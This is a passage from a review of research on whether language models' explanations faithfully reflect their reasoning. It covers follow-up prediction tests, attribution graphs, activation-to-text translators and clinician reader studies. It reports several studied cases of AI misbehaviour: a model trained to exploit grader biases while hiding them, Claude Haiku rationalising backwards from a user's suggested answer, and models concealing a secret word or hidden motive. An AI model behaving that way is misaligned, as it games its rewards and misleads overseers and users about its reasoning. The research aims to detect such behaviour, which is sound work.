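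The researchers measured the precision and generality of explanations. Precision is the share of follow-up questions on which a prediction based on the explanation matched the model's answer, counting only questions to which the explanation implied an answer. Generality is how varied those questions are. When people made the predictions on yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than an explanation written afterwards. As a check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

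People also rated each explanation's plausibility, which had almost no correlation with precision (0.012 by one measure and 0.021 by another). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to please people may not make their explanations more predictive. They argue that noise can't account for the result, because the raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at nearly 0.4. But the study compared only four explanations per question and measured each one's precision on a dozen or fewer follow-up questions, so the precision scores were noisy too. The study found no evidence that more plausible explanations are more predictive, but it could easily have missed a modest correlation.

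The study also collected no forecasts made without explanations. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that people may ignore the explanation and forecast from their own knowledge of the world. Subtracting the accuracy of forecasts made without explanations from the accuracy of those made with them removes much of this problem.

### Eighteen models in 2026

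Mayne and colleagues calculated that difference for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Three of their seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer. The others covered staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The researchers generated the dilemmas. In the other six datasets, each pair consisted of two existing records that differed in at most two features. The staff-turnover records were synthetic, while those in the other five came from real people. There were 7,000 pairs, and every question had two possible answers. Five other language models, mostly smaller ones, made the forecasts.

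Explanations improved the forecasts for every model:

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest gain) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest gain) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

This is the strongest recent evidence that models' explanations contain information about their behaviour. Knowing the right diagnosis would not have been enough to predict the models' answers, since on the heart disease records, for instance, the models were right only about 48% to 61% of the time.

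The gain varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on the diabetes records but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made forecasts worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue ahead and kill four men. Its explanation was that swerving into four women would be an active choice to hit them. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve.

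Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors forecast the model's answer wrongly after reading it. This happened with 5.8% of explanations from Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% from GPT-5.2 and 15.1% from the smallest Qwen model. These rates include some forecasts that would have been wrong anyway, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994, citing mainly her occupation. It gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both features changed at once, so the case doesn't show which one mattered.

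Some predictions fail because the model's own answers vary. To estimate how many, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of a predictor that always named the model's most common answer. Its normalised gain would have been 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gain was about 35% for each. Most of the shortfall therefore has some other cause, such as gaps in the explanations or predictors misreading them.

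When researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning effort, more effort made Claude's explanations slightly more predictive of its other answers but didn't improve GPT-5.2's. In the Qwen models, the explanations written for users predicted behaviour better than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long. A buyer shouldn't assume that a model's explanations are more predictive just because it reasons for longer.

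Mayne and colleagues also present their test as a replacement for cue tests, which they expect to stop working as models learn to resist cues. That hasn't happened yet in medicine, where an unsupported assertion still often misled GPT-5.4.

### Do models know something special about themselves?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of its source. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

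| Family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in all five families. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude's mainly cited her low salary and junior position. When the researchers gave her a longer tenure and a higher degree, only GPT-5.2 changed its prediction. All five predictors correctly anticipated both models' new answers from the models' own explanations, but got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

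Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation. That model had no access to the first one's computation, so most of the gain must come from what the two models share, such as treating similar facts as important. Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they forecast a change in 17–39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 12–20%.

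The evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own behaviour is also mixed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

The gain also depends on the predictor. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from explanations, and the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12. People may gain even less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to forecast GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct forecasts out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

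### Choosing cases that reveal a shortcut

An explanation can predict a model's answers well because the model usually behaves as an expert would, but fail when the model uses a shortcut. Suppose a tester gives 100 changed cases to the invented X-ray classifier, which diagnoses pneumonia whenever it detects the portable-scanner marker. The explanation cites only the opacity, so someone who trusts it will predict pneumonia whenever there is an opacity.

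| Changed cases | Number | Correct forecasts without the explanation | Correct forecasts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity and marker both present or both absent | 90 | 63 | 90 |
| Only one of them present | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 90 |

The normalised gain is 20/30, or 67%, nearly twice the best result in the 2026 study, even though the explanation is an inaccurate account of the model. If the two features diverged in 50 of the 100 cases and the predictor's accuracy without the explanation were still 70%, the same explanation would score −67%.

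Mayne and colleagues used real records partly to avoid impossible patients, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. That is a good reason, but real records also preserve the correlations that shortcuts depend on. For example, in a hospital that uses portable scanners for its sickest patients, most records will resemble the first row of the table.

Karvonen and colleagues looked at behaviour where this problem is likely to be worse. They collected surprising responses and mistakes, mostly from real conversations, and edited the prompts to find the causes. They then tested whether the models' own explanations helped five predictors forecast the effects of the edits. The explanations didn't help for either model. The researchers suggest this may be because explanations work less well for unusual behaviour, but the test was also harder. The predictors had already seen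 the whole conversation, and the edits that made no difference had looked promising to the AI system investigating the behaviour.

In one example of a good edit, the researchers renamed the two inputs of a function in a short program that Gemma 3 27B had to explain. The inputs were originally named "max" and "min", which suggests that the result lies between them, but the arithmetic gives a different range. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were named "a" and "b". A programmer who traced the arithmetic would give the same answer both times, so the drop in errors shows that Gemma was relying on the names.

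In medicine, a tester can write down the expert's rule and the suspected shortcut, then choose cases where they give different answers. Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack and cites the patient's ECG, but the tester suspects that it copies the diagnosis in the referral letter. The tester should create one case that keeps the ECG but changes the diagnosis in the letter, and another that keeps the letter but has a normal ECG. Any other findings that no longer make sense with a normal ECG should change too. Real patients are better when there are enough of them, such as people with an opacity who walked to the radiology department. Otherwise, a clinician should check that the edited patient could exist. The tester should run each case several times and report the results separately from those for other cases, because an overall average can hide them.

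This works only for shortcuts that somebody suspects. To find others, a tester can start from the model's surprising answers, as Karvonen and colleagues did, or select cases in which the predictor's usual assumptions fail. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, generated many kinds of changed questions and kept those where the model and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer. On these questions, the predictor can't succeed by assuming that the model shares its thinking. Training models to write more predictive reasoning raised prediction accuracy by only about 2 points on these general questions, compared with 35 points on questions with planted cues.

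## Comparing an explanation with the model's internal activity

The tests of written reasoning described so far involve changing a model's input and checking what it writes. They can miss a cause that nobody thought to change, and they reveal little about the steps between question and answer. Someone with access to the model's internals can also record its activations, the numbers each part of the network computes as it processes a prompt, and compare them with the explanation. This can reveal a shortcut hidden behind a coherent chain of thought. Barez and colleagues think only this kind of access can do so, which is slightly too strong, since well-chosen changes to the input can also expose a shortcut.

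Newer models make internal access more important. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops Claude and produced much of the research below.

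### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model produced one word of output from one prompt. A language model consists of a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from one word to another, and artificial neurons then process the information at each word. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be unreadable. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get round this in five steps:

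1. They train a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas.
2. They run this copy on a single prompt. Wherever its output differs from the original's, they add the difference back as an unexplained error. They also fix attention to the pattern it had in the original model.
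3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. They remove the features and connections that contribute little. They then name the remaining features by reading texts in which each is active, and group related ones by hand.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or add some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

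The training in the first step minimises

L = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (penalty for active features)

where y is the output of the original neurons in a layer, ŷ is the copy's output, and the sum runs over all the layers. The penalty keeps most features inactive. Nothing in the formula requires the features to mean anything to people, though many of them turn out to.

The third step uses a simple product:

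contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

Suppose a feature for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, receives input from two other features. The "pregnancy" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. The "high blood pressure" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 1.2. If the unexplained error adds 0.3, the total is 3.5. The graph then predicts that switching off the "pregnancy" feature would reduce the total to 1.5.

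The fifth step is essential because the copy may work differently from the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the best copy chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although these excluded the easiest ones. Adding back the errors makes the outputs match exactly, but the two networks may still reach them in different ways.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

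In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) consider this the best available standard for checking an explanation, because "Sacramento" came from the original model and a wrong graph would probably have predicted something else. They add that the features still belong to the copy. The researchers also often had to push features far beyond their normal activity to change an answer, which suggests that the graphs capture only part of what happens in the model.

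### Three explanations and the computations behind them

Lindsey and colleagues found the clearest mismatch in simple addition. Asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answered 95. The graph contained two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other handled only the last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to "ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

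The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding developed separately. Barez and colleagues class such explanations as incomplete rather than false. That seems generous, because the carried 1 has no counterpart in the graph, though the step "6 + 9" has a rough one. The explanation also leaves out the estimate. Haiku wrote the explanation after giving the answer, so the case provides little evidence about reasoning written beforehand.

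An unusually good test supported the name given to the last-digit feature. The same feature was active when Haiku completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication. Haiku predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

In another case, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it could not compute directly. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8 and arrived at 4. According to the graph, Haiku had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's number, the reasoning ended at the new number each time.

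A cue test would have shown that the hint changed the answer, but the graph also shows where the hint entered the reasoning. The 4 led to the 0.8, though a reader would assume the reverse. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, Haiku did calculate the root and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. So the same model wrote a faithful derivation for one problem and a rationalisation for the other. The graph can't show why Haiku used the hint, because the method holds attention patterns fixed and doesn't trace what caused them.

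The medical case involved a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The researchers asked Haiku which one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia. Nobody had mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were already active. Active features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were weaker evidence of an alternative diagnosis. Pregnancy contributed most to the pre-eclampsia features, followed by blood pressure.

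When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders. This is persuasive because the graph already contained that alternative and the researchers added nothing to promote it. Haiku also named pre-eclampsia in the rationale it wrote after answering. On that point, the explanation was both plausible and faithful, though it omitted the competing diagnosis.

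This shows that a model can compute an intermediate diagnosis and use it to choose a question, but not that Haiku weighed the diagnoses as a doctor would. A learned association from "pregnant with high blood pressure" to "pre-eclampsia" to "visual disturbances" would produce much the same graph without any judgement of how probable each disease was. Lindsey and colleagues describe the case as a simple textbook one. In a harder example, a man had gradually worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. That is a good way to tell heart failure from a threatened heart attack, but the researchers couldn't establish whether Haiku chose it for that reason. The features for a threatened heart attack received only weak input from any of his symptoms.

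### Why one line of reasoning can leave out causes

Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the answer in almost every prompt they examined, not just in addition. Even in the Dallas prompt, some features contributed directly to "Austin" without passing through Texas. The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" describes a real route but omits the direct one.

Overlapping routes complicate suppression tests, just as redundant findings complicate ablation tests. If either route to "Austin" can produce the answer by itself, a tester has to suppress both to see an effect.

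A small contribution can also be decisive. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of an automatic grader, including a bias towards chocolate in recipes. The training also penalised the model for mentioning those biases. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the contribution to this answer came from features for ordinary recipes, and little came from features for the grader's biases. But suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". An explanation that gave only the largest contribution would have left out the bias features, even though the answer depended on them.

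Expert explanations usually present a single line of reasoning. A model that learns to write like an expert may therefore describe one line of reasoning even when several parallel processes produced its answer. This can happen even if the model was never trained to hide a motive. The evidence for parallel processes comes mainly from Haiku, a small commercial model that is now two years old, so it is less certain how common they are in the largest current models.

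### Translating activations into text

Attribution graphs take skill to read, so researchers have also trained models to describe activations in words. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. These methods need training examples where researchers already know what the activations contain, for instance because they wrote the instructions that produced them.

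Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that requirement by using two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short passages of text. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. The researchers score the result as

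variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean. The systems for three Claude models, including the large Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method has uncovered influences that a model's own text didn't mention. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the verbaliser's text suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, the model ignored a tool's output and repeated an earlier answer. The verbaliser's text described this, and an attribution graph confirmed it. A similar check could be useful in a hospital when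 a model's explanation cites a new laboratory result as the basis for its answer.

The text can also be wrong. One description of a poem mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description's general theme was usually right even when its details were invented, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more reliable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says its researchers read the text for themes and look for independent confirmation. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way.

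### Is the translation faithful?

This method checks one explanation by producing another, which also needs checking. Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that the text describes it correctly. Suppose a verbaliser for the X-ray classifier writes "opacity" whenever the activation represents the portable-scanner marker, and the reconstructor learns to turn "opacity" back into that activation. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the text names the wrong feature.

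Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require the text to be faithful or even readable. They first train the verbaliser on ordinary summaries, then penalise it for drifting too far from that style. This makes it less likely to develop a private code, but it could still write a mistaken explanation in ordinary language.

They also tested whether editing the text could change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, and the verbaliser's text indicated a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line:

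change = activation from edited text − activation from original text

The model switched to "mouse" or the related rhyme "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the text has some causal connection to the output. Discussing a similar experiment, Šekrst and Geld point out that the added activation carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a new instruction. The experiment can't show whether the original state was a plan, a belief or just a tendency towards a certain word. Removing content without adding any, as in the pre-eclampsia test, is less prone to this problem.

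Other researchers check the claims in the text one by one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it but, by design, doesn't test whether the model used that information later. An activation may contain a patient's ethnicity even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on it, and only an intervention can show whether the diagnosis does.

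More training doesn't solve the problem of invented details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims in the original method did not fall as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, standard training made the text more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. The paper's method, Flow-NLA, trains the verbaliser to describe the whole range of activations compatible with a text instead of a single one. It kept the gains in prediction and limited the growth in invented details.

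Hospitals often adapt an existing model, and its verbaliser may not work on the adapted version. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that a model's verbaliser could be reused on lightly adapted versions of that model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model they tested. They also used the verbaliser to describe how adaptation had changed the activations. For most of the models that had learned to conceal a secret word, the description revealed the word.

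### What these methods can't yet do

Researchers have become less confident that they can explain a whole model this way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move away from that goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A year later, Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to obtain, but that translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on these translation tools, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

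The Jacobian lens, a simpler tool, reads out concepts at intermediate layers by using how small changes in activations affect later ones. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. In a medical model, such a tool might reveal a diagnosis that never appears in the written reasoning. A researcher would still have to suppress the model's representation of that diagnosis to find out whether it affected the answer.

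There is very little evidence about medical models. The October 2026 review by Jiang and colleagues includes only one clinical study of faithfulness, and that study did not examine activations. The review was selective and one person screened the sources, so it may have missed relevant work. The pre-eclampsia case doesn't provide the missing evidence, because Haiku is a general-purpose model and the researchers tested suppression on only one patient description.

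The time, money and access these checks require limit who can run them. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Someone must first train the copy, which is expensive for a large model. A text-based system needs reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, and then generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Customers of a commercial service normally can't see the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained systems for several open models, so people can try the method on those models without paying for the training.

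These methods also cover only part of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The text-based systems each examine one layer. Finding no trace of a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use one. In an auditing exercise reported by Anthropic, an investigator tried to find a model's hidden motive without access to the data that had created it. The investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the text-based method, and in less than 3% with other tools.

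Researchers' own expectations are another source of error. They choose which graphs to study and how to name and group the features, and they may prefer an interpretation that makes medical sense. For example, they might name a feature "pre-eclampsia" when it responds to any pregnant patient with high blood pressure. Lindsey and colleagues guard against this by settling the feature names and groups before they measure the effects of suppression. But suppressing a misnamed feature could still produce the expected change if the feature is usually active when the condition it is named after is present.

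In a stricter check, someone who hasn't seen the patient's case would name the features. The researchers could then record each feature's activity in cases that help distinguish between its possible names, such as a pregnant woman whose high blood pressure began years earlier and who has no other sign of pre-eclampsia. If a feature named "pre-eclampsia" is as active for her as for women who have the condition, the name is probably wrong.

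## Measuring what explanations do to their readers

The tests described so far compare an explanation with the model. Only an experiment with readers can show whether the explanation helps them make better decisions. The main danger to look for is over-reliance, following a system's advice when it is wrong.

### What a reader study needs

To detect over-reliance, a study has to include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. In such a study, any explanation that makes people follow advice more often will look helpful. The study also needs a condition in which people get the advice without an explanation, since advice alone often changes decisions. And it should report results for right and wrong advice separately, because an average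 over both can hide the harm done when people follow wrong advice.

Suppose doctors use a system that is right for 900 of 1,000 patients:

| Correct decisions | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice is right (900 patients) | 720 (80%) | 765 (85%) |
| When the advice is wrong (100 patients) | 50 (50%) | 30 (30%) |
| Total | 770 (77%) | 795 (79.5%) |

The explanation raises average accuracy by 2.5 points, but it also raises the doctors' mistakes after wrong advice from 50 to 70. If those mistakes are missed cancers, the hospital may prefer the advice alone. The change in average accuracy also depends on how often the system is right. At another hospital, where it is right for only 70% of patients, the same percentages give an average accuracy of 71% with advice alone and 68.5% with the explanation.

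Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, studied a task with no simple right or wrong answer: they asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They defined over-reliance as relying on the model when its estimate was worse than the clinician's own, and under-reliance as not relying on it when its estimate was better. The model's estimates cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3, which was not a significant change.

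The effect of explanations varied widely around that average. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% without explanations to 98% with them, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians became less accurate. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit, so a hospital can't assume that the average result applies to its own staff.

### Lay people and doctors judging skin images

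The dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues meet all three requirements. In the first, 623 members of the public each classified 12 photographs as showing a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some groups also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V.

AI assistance raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% overall. The table gives the change for each group in percentage points:

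| What people saw | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations gave the best average results because the AI was usually right, but they did the most harm when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the AI would have to be right more than about 58% of the time for written explanations to beat the bare prediction.

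In every group, the loss from wrong advice was 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain from right advice. This suggests that the explanations mostly changed how often people followed the AI, without making them better at recognising its mistakes. The loss can exceed the gain simply because people who are usually right have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. After statistical adjustment, the loss when the AI erred was 4.8 points larger with written explanations than with the bare prediction, but the size of this extra harm is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

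Written explanations influenced people even when dermatologists had rated the text poorly. When the AI was right, people followed these explanations more readily than equally poor heatmaps. When it was wrong, the text weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The lead author, Orson Xu, reports the same two effects for the published version (about 13% and about 21%) in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

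The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by about 26 percentage points and a written explanation by about 18, but the difference was not significant. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

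Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues call this resilience, but the doctors would have got few of these cases right even without the AI. Each doctor saw an average of about 2.5 cases in which the AI was wrong, or roughly 380 across all doctors. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have got about 44 of those right on their own, or 11 for each type of explanation. Accuracy also wouldn't change if a doctor switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

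The researchers also labelled participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI got right. By this measure, 320 medical students who did the same task were more deferential than the doctors. But someone with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still be labelled deferential about three times in four, because they would probably also be wrong on the two or three images that the AI got wrong. The label therefore partly measures weak diagnostic skill, which may also explain why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

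Expertise may still protect people. Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. Testing this properly would require cases that doctors usually get right without help.

The timing of the AI's advice may matter too. The share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when doctors saw the AI's prediction and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, so Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. However, the order made no significant difference to accuracy by the end of the experiment. Earlier research on diagnostic aids, cited in a radiology study discussed below, found that suggestions helped most when doctors received them before forming a first hypothesis.

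None of this measures the effect of a faithful explanation, since GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's reasons.

### The dermatologist-like melanoma system

The "dermatologist-like" system from 2024 linked its explanations more closely to its diagnoses, because it computed each diagnosis from characteristics it had detected. Chanda and colleagues tested it on 116 clinicians, who worked first without AI, then with the predicted diagnosis, and then with the explanation as well.

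| | No AI | Prediction alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanation raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. Their accuracy also rose slightly, but that could easily be chance. The rise in their agreement with wrong predictions could also be chance, but its confidence interval runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11, so the study can't rule out a serious increase in over-reliance.

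Clinicians trusted the system slightly more when it gave the same reasons they had given, though the correlation was only 0.087. They trusted predictions that the system marked as uncertain about as much as those it marked as confident, with average ratings of 6.96 and 6.95 on a scale up to 10.

A second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find that explanations improved accuracy. It showed 16 images each to 76 dermatologists and tracked their eye movements. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations, a significant gain of 2.8 points. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

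All the dermatologists first saw the images with only the prediction, then saw the same images again with explanations. No group saw the images twice with only the prediction, so some of the gain may come from a second look. The researchers argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a second look could help even someone who had forgotten the first. The headline figure also averages over right and wrong predictions, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped dermatologists catch the system's errors.

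The researchers had also changed the model. To train it on images without expert annotations, they gave it one output for the diagnosis and another for the characteristics. The displayed characteristics had determined the diagnosis in 2024, but they no longer did. So the significant gain came with the version whose structure gave a weaker guarantee of faithfulness. Other differences could also explain the gain, because the new version was more accurate, it displayed only its most confident explanation, and the dermatologists had fewer other tasks to do. The result therefore doesn't show that faithfulness was unhelpful, but it does support Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that better decisions are poor evidence of faithfulness.

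Other studies with this sequence of phases have also found that most of the benefit comes from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and this was one of them.

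### Text, heatmaps and wrong advice on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text and heatmap explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images, 20 with each of four kinds of support: advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with text, and advice with both. The advice was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how correct each explanation was, which measures groundedness.

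Averaged over all the images, participants were about equally accurate with each of the four kinds of support. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

Good explanations of wrong advice were especially misleading. When the advice was wrong but the radiologists had rated the explanation as relatively correct, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the system than when they saw no explanation. In one case, highly rated explanations led participants to accept the system's wrong suggestion of bleeding into the lungs. Checking that an explanation is grounded therefore doesn't prevent over-reliance.

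Explanations helped when they were good for correct advice and poor for wrong advice. In those cases, text and a heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with advice alone. This finding is hard to apply because a hospital can't tell in advance which advice is wrong.

The participants' preferences didn't reflect any of this. They liked text most and heatmaps least, and on average they thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all the systems were equally accurate.

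Heatmaps have their own weakness, since readers may not recognise the faults the maps reveal. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a deliberately biased model. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. 226 randomly chosen participants saw explanations with the AI's predictions, and the other 231 saw no explanations.

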